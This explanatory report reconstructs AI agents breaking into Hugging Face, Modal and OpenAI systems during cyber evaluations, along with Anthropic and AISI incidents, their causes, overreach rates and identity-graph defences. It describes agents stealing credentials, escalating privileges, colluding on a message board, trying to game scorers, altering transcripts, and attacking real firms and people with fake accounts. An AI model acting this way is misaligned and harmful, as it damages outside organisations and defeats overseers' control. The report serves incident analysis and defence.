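That morning, agents also found an application on Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer was using the application to run CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform remained secure (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison's notes on the Black Hat talk instead mention a weak key. Agents ran their first command in the application at 08:30 and had interactive control with administrator rights by 20:16.

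The rented sandbox at Modal was much more useful to the agents than the package store, Artifactory. Artifactory could relay only certain kinds of request, but at Modal the agents could run whole programs and log in to other services. Unlike their original sandbox, this one was not subject to OpenAI's network controls. The agents launched the attack on Hugging Face from there.

The agents also used other people's accounts elsewhere. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services. The agents used one as a relay and another to store data, and they looked at the other two without changing anything.

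#### Fourteen credentials

On the morning of July 9, the agent that had founded the board came across a Hugging Face dataset with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym. The dataset's owner approved each access request by hand, so the agent began the search for Hugging Face credentials by asking the board whether anyone had a login.

A day later, another agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset and posted them. Wijk and colleagues mention only two that worked, but OpenAI reports that the agent confirmed write access for the accounts behind all 14. While the group was using strangers' accounts to look for data, some of its agents requested access to private datasets in the normal way, and a few got it.

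At this point the agents could do what an ordinary Hugging Face user can do, which includes uploading datasets.

#### Production workers

When someone uploads a dataset, programs called workers on Hugging Face's servers open it to prepare a preview. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how the workers read one file format, and a worker returned its own settings, including production credentials. The agent could not yet run commands, but the credentials were on the board 26 minutes later.

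Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to work on Hugging Face. At 16:07, one of them used a second flaw in dataset handling to run a command on a worker. That evening, an agent installed a small control program on several workers so that agents could send commands to all of them and collect the results. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

An agent on one worker then gained full control of the physical or virtual machine that hosted the worker. This was Privilege Escalation, since the agent stayed on the same machine. Around midnight, the agent used the worker's service account to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, it listed about 54 destinations and entered a cluster, which was lateral movement even under the strict definitions.

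OpenAI calls the resulting access equivalent to an administrator's, but also describes it as read-only. Early on July 12, another agent started a container with access to the underlying machine in a second connected cluster, which showed that the group could also make changes. The agents went from a first command on one worker to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

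#### Private code and test data

Between July 11 and 13, the agents collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's messaging platform and its private network. They connected the Modal sandbox to that network and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which made an automated system run some of their code. Someone closed the proposal before the change could reach production.

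The agents took much less customer data than their access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which says the customer content accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or packages that its users rely on.

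The attack had shrunk before Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them but could not identify it. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on July 13.

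### Movement inside OpenAI

The agents were also moving through OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as separate activity that did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, although it involved some of the same agents and the same package store.

The intrusion began on July 9, when an agent tried to make its test target start from an image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs) that the agent controlled. It exploited a flaw that let it put its image in the store under the name of a trusted one. This matches Taint Shared Content, the lateral movement technique that fit the message board poorly, because the agent planted code in a shared place for another system to run. OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran the code.

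On July 13, agents exploited another flaw in Artifactory and copied the key that the store used to sign administrator tokens. They could then make valid tokens, which gave them control of the store again one week after the rebuild. This step combines Credential Access, because they copied the key, with Privilege Escalation, because they had started with access only to packages.

The agents moved furthest on July 19, in two separate test runs. In one, they found that the machine running them had a publicly known Linux flaw, adapted an existing exploit and gained full control of the machine. They then moved through the connected systems. According to Willison's notes, they picked up cloud credentials and used service accounts that had more permissions than necessary.

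The agents in the other run came from a different internal model. They found a signing key and working code that earlier agents had left in a part of the store anyone could read, and used both to become administrators. This resembles Persistence, except that the earlier agents had finished and later ones got their access from the files left behind.

By the end, agents had administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and had read 956 secrets from a cloud secret store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They had also created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products.

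At 17:34, one of the agents also captured a flag by exploiting its target as the test intended. An alert had brought in OpenAI's responders earlier that day, and they began stopping the runs three minutes after the capture.

### How large it was

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main board between July 8 and 13. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

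The number of messages depends on what counts as one. The agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and stored each piece as a separate entry, so the board contained about 1.2 million entries. The investigators put the pieces back together before counting messages.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, such as commands and test submissions, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. Most of the evidence came from logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the rented Modal sandbox and compared with its own. The count starts at 02:28 on July 9, about two days before the agents first obtained credentials from a production worker, so it includes preparation that happened elsewhere. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* puts the time inside Hugging Face at about two and a half of the four and a half days.

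These totals can't be converted into one another. An agent might post a question on the board that led to no action at Hugging Face, or run a script that produced hundreds of actions without posting anything. The average of about 25 actions per attacker (17,600 divided by 700) means little, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover and the 700 may include agents that joined briefly.

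The two counts also reflect what each side could see. The summary in Hugging Face's timeline uses the singular "the agent" throughout. Much of the traffic came through the one rented sandbox, which would make hundreds of agents look like a single intruder to anyone without OpenAI's records.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI first said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face concluded the same. In the passage that Schneier quotes, it wrote that the agent meant to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own".

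Wijk and colleagues think learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so there would be no genuine solution to steal. Agents had also worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of founding the board. They held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by another route. Records of other test runs on Hugging Face might have shown them how to get past the check they expected.

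OpenAI describes both motives in its August account. It calls the search for solutions a primary driver of the incident, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

The scorer explanation has better evidence because Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents wrote while deciding what to do. It also explains why agents that already had a flag carried on. Hugging Face had to infer a motive from commands and downloads, and an agent with either aim would have wanted the same datasets.

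The agents' goals differed. According to OpenAI, the one that found the Modal application was looking for solutions. The board's early coordinator pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's systems controlled the ExploitGym targets, which would have let agents replace them with easier ones. It seemed to drop the idea when others found no connection. If the investigators are right about the majority, taking the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

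### How well the evidence supports this account

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-supported part of the story. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI. It described how the attacker entered through a malicious dataset, took control of the underlying machine, stole credentials and moved laterally into several clusters. OpenAI later found some of the same credentials in its own investigation. The fuller accounts are less independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

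The outside investigation mainly adds detail about the agents' reasoning and their use of the board. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers answered questions. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

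OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and all but one of the transcripts the investigators describe date from July 7 or later. The notes in May and the compromise of OpenAI's cluster on July 19 fell outside that period. The only account of those events is OpenAI's, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not try to confirm. They also relied on the two companies for technical details of the break-in at Hugging Face.

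OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers can't check this. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

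The transcripts were also too long for any team to read in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it summarised the draft change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and had a misleading description. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the model's work but doubt that they would have caught them all.

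The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents also altered parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and all the alterations they found were small.

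## Why agents leave their assigned scope

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had concluded that they could not pass their test honestly. That alone doesn't explain the attack, because the agents could have given up. OpenAI and Anthropic have each investigated why their agents left their assigned scope, and both found several causes acting together. Some of their evidence comes from experiments that changed one condition at a time, and some only from patterns in the records.

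### Blocked and impossible tasks

An agent has little to gain from looking further if it can finish its task with the access it already has. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI reports no model has ever solved in its tests. These 198 make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

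Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard, and others are probably impossible, because not every flaw in a program can be exploited. The 47-fold difference may also overstate the effect of being stuck, since an agent that solves its task early has less time to find the board.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, that the company found among 141,006 of its own test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

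All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies. Irregular, a company that designs and helps run such tests for Anthropic, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions did not define which systems were in scope.

| Model | What happened to the task | What the model did to real systems | How it reacted to signs that they were real |
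|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | The model accidentally made its own target unreachable | Gained administrator rights on an outsider's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information | Hardly ever considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model attacked the intended target but could not get the flag | Broke into a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and, in one run, deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
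| Mythos 5 | The model planned to plant a software package that the fictional company would install | Published the package on a public registry and used credentials from a system that installed it to enter a security company's database | Explained the signs away as parts of a simulation |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |

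In at least three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it lost its target or failed to find the flag on it. Anthropic is unsure whether Mythos 5's plan was the intended solution.

An experiment with the internal research model gives better evidence that the lack of a way out mattered. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with an added instruction that the model could end the task with a command, without losing credit, if the environment had failed. When the replay started at the moment the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit without any such offer, but its abort command failed because of another configuration mistake, and it tried to give up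 seven more times.

### Long persistence

Developers want agents that do not give up at the first obstacle. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI let agents do different amounts of reasoning on a task, in some cases far more than its products allow. The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to take part in the message board. OpenAI also found that agents often turned to methods further out of bounds as they kept working.

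Agents leave their assigned scope partly because their runs are long. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance of leaving its scope at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of this length, with between 10 and 34 hours of active work each. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company.

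The chance may not stay constant, though. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than 1,300 actions later, it almost never did. The figure later rose again to about 40%, after the software had condensed the model's long working record. This suggests that the accumulated record was affecting the model's judgement.

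Anthropic also replayed the run with a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time if it read the reminder immediately before acting, but 40% if three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun. It saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents.

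### Shortcuts rewarded in training

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. If the model earns a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens the cheating.

OpenAI found examples of this in the training of the models behind the July intrusion. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a specified time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. Neither task was a hacking exercise. OpenAI then reviewed the models' reasoning in past training runs and found that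 out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more frequent during one run that contributed to the research model.

That increase doesn't prove that the rewards caused the probing, because a model also becomes more capable during training and may find more openings as a result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test of the cause, in which the company trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal and outside systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model from before this training did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

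Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with easy exploits so that it would measure willingness rather than skill. An Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of eight production models did so in any run.

This is strong evidence that rewarding shortcuts can produce overreach, but the experiment used a higher proportion of flawed environments than ordinary training does. The number in ordinary training is still not negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use because of problems that included cheating and broken tasks.

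The cause of Mythos 5's behaviour is less clear. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. It found milder examples in training, but they did not become more common as training progressed, and it could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably contributed. The first version's training included some tasks that were impossible to complete for a legitimate reason, and it earned a reward on these only for accepting this and stopping. The second version trained without those tasks and lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second because employees found it much more usable, but now calls removing the tasks a mistake. When Anthropic continued training from a midway point with a broader set of such tasks, the resulting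 model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

### False beliefs about what is in scope

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Claude had been wrong about where it was, arguably for good reason, because Anthropic had told it that there was no internet access and realistic-looking targets are normal in such exercises. The company was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had decided to stop.

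In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. The company now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, by which it meant a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

Mythos 5 provides the best evidence for the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model said that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%,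 but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

If a false belief was causing the model's behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed the behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet had that effect. After reading it, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

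Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic questioned it during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time that it had authorization. In replays, it acted against the real site 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established barely changed that rate, to 67%. Adding a notice on the site that prohibited access cut the rate to 23%, nearly all of it only reading, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. The model's belief that it had permission affected its actions, but it had hardly examined that belief. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

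The internal research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays.

The operational explanation is still right about prevention, since a properly sealed environment would have kept all four models away from outsiders. It explains less about an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network on July 28. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found that in ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed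 at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

AISI (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The code was never merged, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI accepted that its test design choices had helped make the behaviour possible.

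*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the case in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

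A model's statement that a system is part of its task is therefore weak evidence that a mistake about scope caused its actions. A better test is to change the facts and see whether the model acts differently. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 gave different results on this test.

### The example of other agents

According to Wijk and colleagues, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Typically, such an agent had been given an impossible task and came across the message board while looking for a way to cheat. Some reacted with great excitement.

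The group also changed what individual agents worked on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments from the board's main coordinator, often through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. An owner who knew only an agent's original task could not have predicted this behavior.

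OpenAI thinks training made such cooperation more likely. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to when the tool was switched off. Agents in training often wrote their first notes only as a memory aid or to test a system, and began collaborating when other agents found the notes. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

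It is hard to say how much other agents' example added to the remaining causes. Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack gave the model a task it could not complete honestly and a message board with notes on how to carry out the attack. The eight production models still did not attack, so finding such notes is not enough to make every model do so. Agents can also leave their scope without other agents present, since each run in Anthropic's own incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone.

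### Overreach in ordinary work

Most of this evidence comes from exercises in which someone told a model to attack a system. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use. Milder forms do occur outside such exercises.

A gap in an agent's instructions can be enough for it to leave its assigned scope, even when nothing blocks its task. Anthropic's October report on real websites includes a false tip to the police, a case described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled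 in a tip form and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam.

Other cases in the report look more like responses to an obstacle. Claude got around the token and fee restrictions mentioned earlier, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. These cases came from both evaluations and Anthropic's internal use of Claude, and Anthropic considers all of them significantly less severe than the break-ins.

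Two incidents described earlier also arose during everyday work, and neither agent had instructions to attack anything. A coding agent began searching for other tokens after a login error blocked its task. Another agent mistakenly took the word "continue" as permission to install software.

Anthropic tested whether the tendency extends beyond hacking by simulating tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

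### How often it happens

Researchers have measured overreach in several ways, and the results range from a few runs in 100,000 to more than four in five.

| Setting | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review of past test runs | Break-in at a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%) |
| Ordinary agent tasks tested by Zhang and colleagues | At least one unauthorized action | 19.2% of 6,864 runs |
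| AISI's hacking challenge with live internet access | Unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise with no solution in scope | At least one severely harmful action | Mythos 5: 82%; Mythos 5.1: 33%; Opus 5: 31% |
| Anthropic's simulated coding and operations tasks | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary | Mythos 5: 59%; Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
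| Anthropic's deliberately weakened sandbox, November 2026 | Use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The figure of nine in 43 runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If those 43 runs are among the 122 that AISI reviewed, as the totals suggest, the other models together took unsanctioned actions in one of the remaining 79 runs.

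A model's rate of overreach depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding and operations tasks, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the simulated hacking exercises. Comparing models on the same test is more informative. Mythos 5.2's weakened-sandbox rate is about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's, which is a large improvement if the two models would differ as much in real work.

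Agents' behavior in tests might not predict their behavior on real systems, because models can often tell that they are in a test. In the simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Such a model might be more careful with real systems, but a model that behaves well because it suspects someone is checking might be less careful when nobody is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize that they are being evaluated.

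A test rate also leaves out how often the tempting situation arises. For a given kind of situation:

overreach per task = share of tasks that create the situation × rate of overreach in that situation

The tests measure how often agents leave their scope in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises in deployment. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and one in 1,000 resembles those in the weakened sandbox. The company would see about three cases a day at the rate for Mythos 5.2, and 39 at the rate for Mythos 5. If only one task in 100,000 were similar, it would see roughly one case a month with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says it does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear authorization occur in deployment. It also thinks its simulated hacking exercise gives higher rates than a fixed test would, because the program that runs the exercise actively tries to provoke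 bad behaviour.

Deployed agents usually work under instructions and safeguards that these tests remove. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

Counts of real incidents are more likely to be too low, because somebody has to notice each one. Anthropic missed the January break-in in its July review. By the time it published that review, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and it reports that neither had detected the intrusion.

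## How access spreads through shared services, and how to cut the paths

The damage an overreaching agent can do depends partly on which systems it can reach through its credentials, network connections and shared services. An owner can change these routes without knowing why the agent exceeds its scope. Security researchers study such routes by drawing them as a graph.

### The identity graph

An identity graph has a node for each machine, account or group, and an arrow from one node to another if control of the first gives access to the second. For an agent that starts at node s, the reachable access is:

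R(s) = every node at the end of a chain of arrows that starts at s

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used such a graph to study "identity snowball attacks". When Alice logs in to a computer, it stores a ticket that lets it act on her behalf, so she doesn't have to keep retyping her password. An intruder who controls that computer can use her ticket on every other machine she administers, then use the tickets other people have left on those machines to reach still more. To capture this, the graph needs only arrows from a machine to the accounts that logged in to it, from an account to its groups, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administer.

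BloodHound, an open-source tool, maps these relationships in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. Attackers and defenders both use it. *2025 State of Attack Path Management*, from BloodHound's developer, SpecterOps, distinguishes access graphs from attack graphs. An access graph shows which users have access to which resources, and companies commonly use it for audits, according to *Rethinking Identity Risk Through Attack Paths* in Today's General Counsel. An attack graph also shows how someone could chain those permissions. For an agent, the access graph corresponds roughly to permitted access and the attack graph to reachable access.

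### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox, and the agent installs components from a package store that the company's build system also uses. The company draws a graph of this setup with seven nodes and eight arrows.

| From | To | Why the first gives access to the second | Can the company do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Package store | The agent installs components from the store | No |
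| Sandbox | Host machine | Programs in the sandbox can obtain the host's cloud credentials | Yes |
| Package store | Build system | The build system runs code from any package in the store | Yes, by accepting only approved packages |
| Host machine | Secret store | The host's account can read every secret | Yes |
| Build system | Secret store | The build system looks up passwords there | No |
| Build system | Deployment account | The build system holds the account's token so that it can release software | No |
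| Secret store | Deployment account | Somebody saved a spare copy of the token | Yes |
| Deployment account | Production cluster | The account administers the cluster | No |

Installing a component should only require reading from the store. But OpenAI's agents found ways to write to their store even after the company had reduced their permissions, so the first arrow is based on the assumption that the agent can alter packages.

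From the sandbox, the agent can reach the store and the host in one step, the build system and the secret store in two, and the deployment account in three. It can reach the production cluster in four, even though nobody gave the sandbox access to production. The table below shows what happens when the company removes arrows.

| Arrows removed | What the agent can still reach | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
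| None | Everything | 6 |
| Secret store → deployment account | Everything | 6 |
| Sandbox → host | Package store, build system, secret store, deployment account, production cluster | 5 |
| Package store → build system | Package store, host, secret store, deployment account, production cluster | 5 |
| Sandbox → host and package store → build system | Package store | 1 |

The company must cut at least two arrows to block access to the deployment account, because two of the routes to it have no arrow in common. One goes through the package store and the build system, and the other goes through the host and the secret store. The only single cut that would protect production is the arrow from the deployment account to the cluster, which every route uses, but removing it would also stop the company from releasing software.

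On the first route, the only arrow the company can do without is the one from the package store to the build system. On the second, instead of cutting the sandbox off from the host's credentials, it could stop the host from reading secrets, which would leave the agent with two nodes, or delete the spare token, which would leave it with three. Any of these three cuts protects production when combined with the cut on the first route, but cutting closer to the sandbox leaves the agent with fewer nodes.

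Two cuts are enough only if the map is complete. If the agent finds a flaw that gives it control of the host, the arrow from sandbox to host returns, and the agent can again reach five nodes, including production. If the company has also made the third cut, which stops the host from reading secrets, the agent can reach only the host and the store. The third cut therefore protects the company against an arrow missing from the map.

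The graph can also overstate an agent's access, because some steps need two things at once. For example, a program can do little with a database password if it has no network path to the database.

### Choosing cuts in a large network

A real company's network is too large for anyone to compare cuts by hand. Dunagan and colleagues tested their system, Heat-ray, on eight and a half days of records from an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. The resulting graph had about 4.5 million arrows. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other machines.

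Heat-ray looks for cuts that make this ratio small:

cost of the arrows removed ÷ number of pairs of machines that the cut separates

The system has no advance measure of how much a change would disrupt people's work, so it proposes changes, records which ones a person accepts, and uses the answers to estimate how disruptive the others would be. The first round led to 78 changes, such as removing administrator rights from groups with thousands of members. In the graph, these changes reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453, and after ten rounds the number was down to 41.

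Dunagan and colleagues also tried simpler rules. Taking administrator rights away from the groups with the most members and machines left more than 500 dangerous starting points, even though it removed slightly more group rights than Heat-ray did. Allowing each powerful account to log in to only one machine left more than 770. Using both rules together left more than 240. Each rule is based on only one node and its immediate neighbours, so it can leave in place a modest-looking arrow that joins two large parts of the network.

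Heat-ray has to allow for an intruder who could start almost anywhere. An agent's owner has an easier problem because they know where the agent starts. They need to find the set of arrows that takes the least effort to remove and that separates one starting point from one target. Computers solve this standard problem exactly and quickly, whereas Heat-ray has to approximate. The difficult part for the owner is drawing the arrows.

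### Paths that recur in cloud systems

Identity snowball attacks depend on the tickets that machines store when people log in. But agents work mostly in cloud systems, where programs log in to other programs. The July 2026 incident involved several kinds of arrow that are common in those systems.

When many workloads share a credential, they can all use it to get out of their own environments, as they could with OpenAI's shared credential for the package store until July.

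Service-account tokens are another common path. Kubernetes, the most widely used software for managing clusters, runs programs in isolated packages called containers. By default, it puts a service-account token in a file inside each container, where any code running there can read it. A cloud metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get information about itself, is a similar path. It often provides temporary credentials for the machine's own account, and any program on the machine can request them if nothing blocks the address.

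How far an agent can move depends on what the account it has taken over is allowed to do. At Hugging Face, one worker's service account could read the secret that opened the company's clusters. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained a different worker's machine credentials from the metadata service. According to OpenAI, that agent could read the records of the machine and its container, but the cluster denied its requests for wider lists and for secrets. Both agents had code running on a production worker, but narrow permissions stopped the second agent.

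An intruder with a stolen password can usually get into one account, but an intruder with a signing key can make valid tokens for any account that relies on that key. Agents used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge a token and download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Changing that user's password might not have stopped them, because they had never needed it. Defenders have to replace the key and every token it signed.

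#### The confused deputy

Some services fetch an address on a caller's behalf. If the service can reach places that the caller cannot, the caller may be able to use its access. Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In his example, a compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to a directory that contained the company's billing file. A user with no right to change that file named it as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

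The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and did not track which one it was using. A permission check on the billing file could not help, because the compiler was allowed to write there. Hardy's remedy was to have the caller pass the permission along with the file name, so that the service could do for the caller only what the caller could already do.

OpenAI's package store was a deputy of this kind, because it relayed agents' requests to places the agents couldn't reach themselves. On June 12, one request reached an address on the store's server that only that server could contact, and the store returned the answer to the agent. The owner can't simply remove this path, because the store exists to fetch packages for workloads without internet access. But they can limit which addresses the store contacts, or fill it in advance with approved packages so that it doesn't need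 to fetch any.

### What authorised attackers found

The same kinds of path exist in organisations outside AI research. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests, in which specialists attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences, and publishes some of the results. CISA (2023) described a test of a large infrastructure operator, and a July 2024 report covered one at a federal agency. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* followed in November 2024. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) and eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describe simultaneous tests of a government services organisation and a water utility, which CISA published in August 2026.

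| Organisation | Starting point | Path | What the team reached | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | Lasting access to the network | From site to site | Systems next to the most sensitive ones | Nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | An unpatched server and, separately, a fraudulent email | A former employee's password file on an open shared drive, then administrators' sessions | The whole Windows network and a machine at a partner organisation | The security team did not discover the intrusion in five months |
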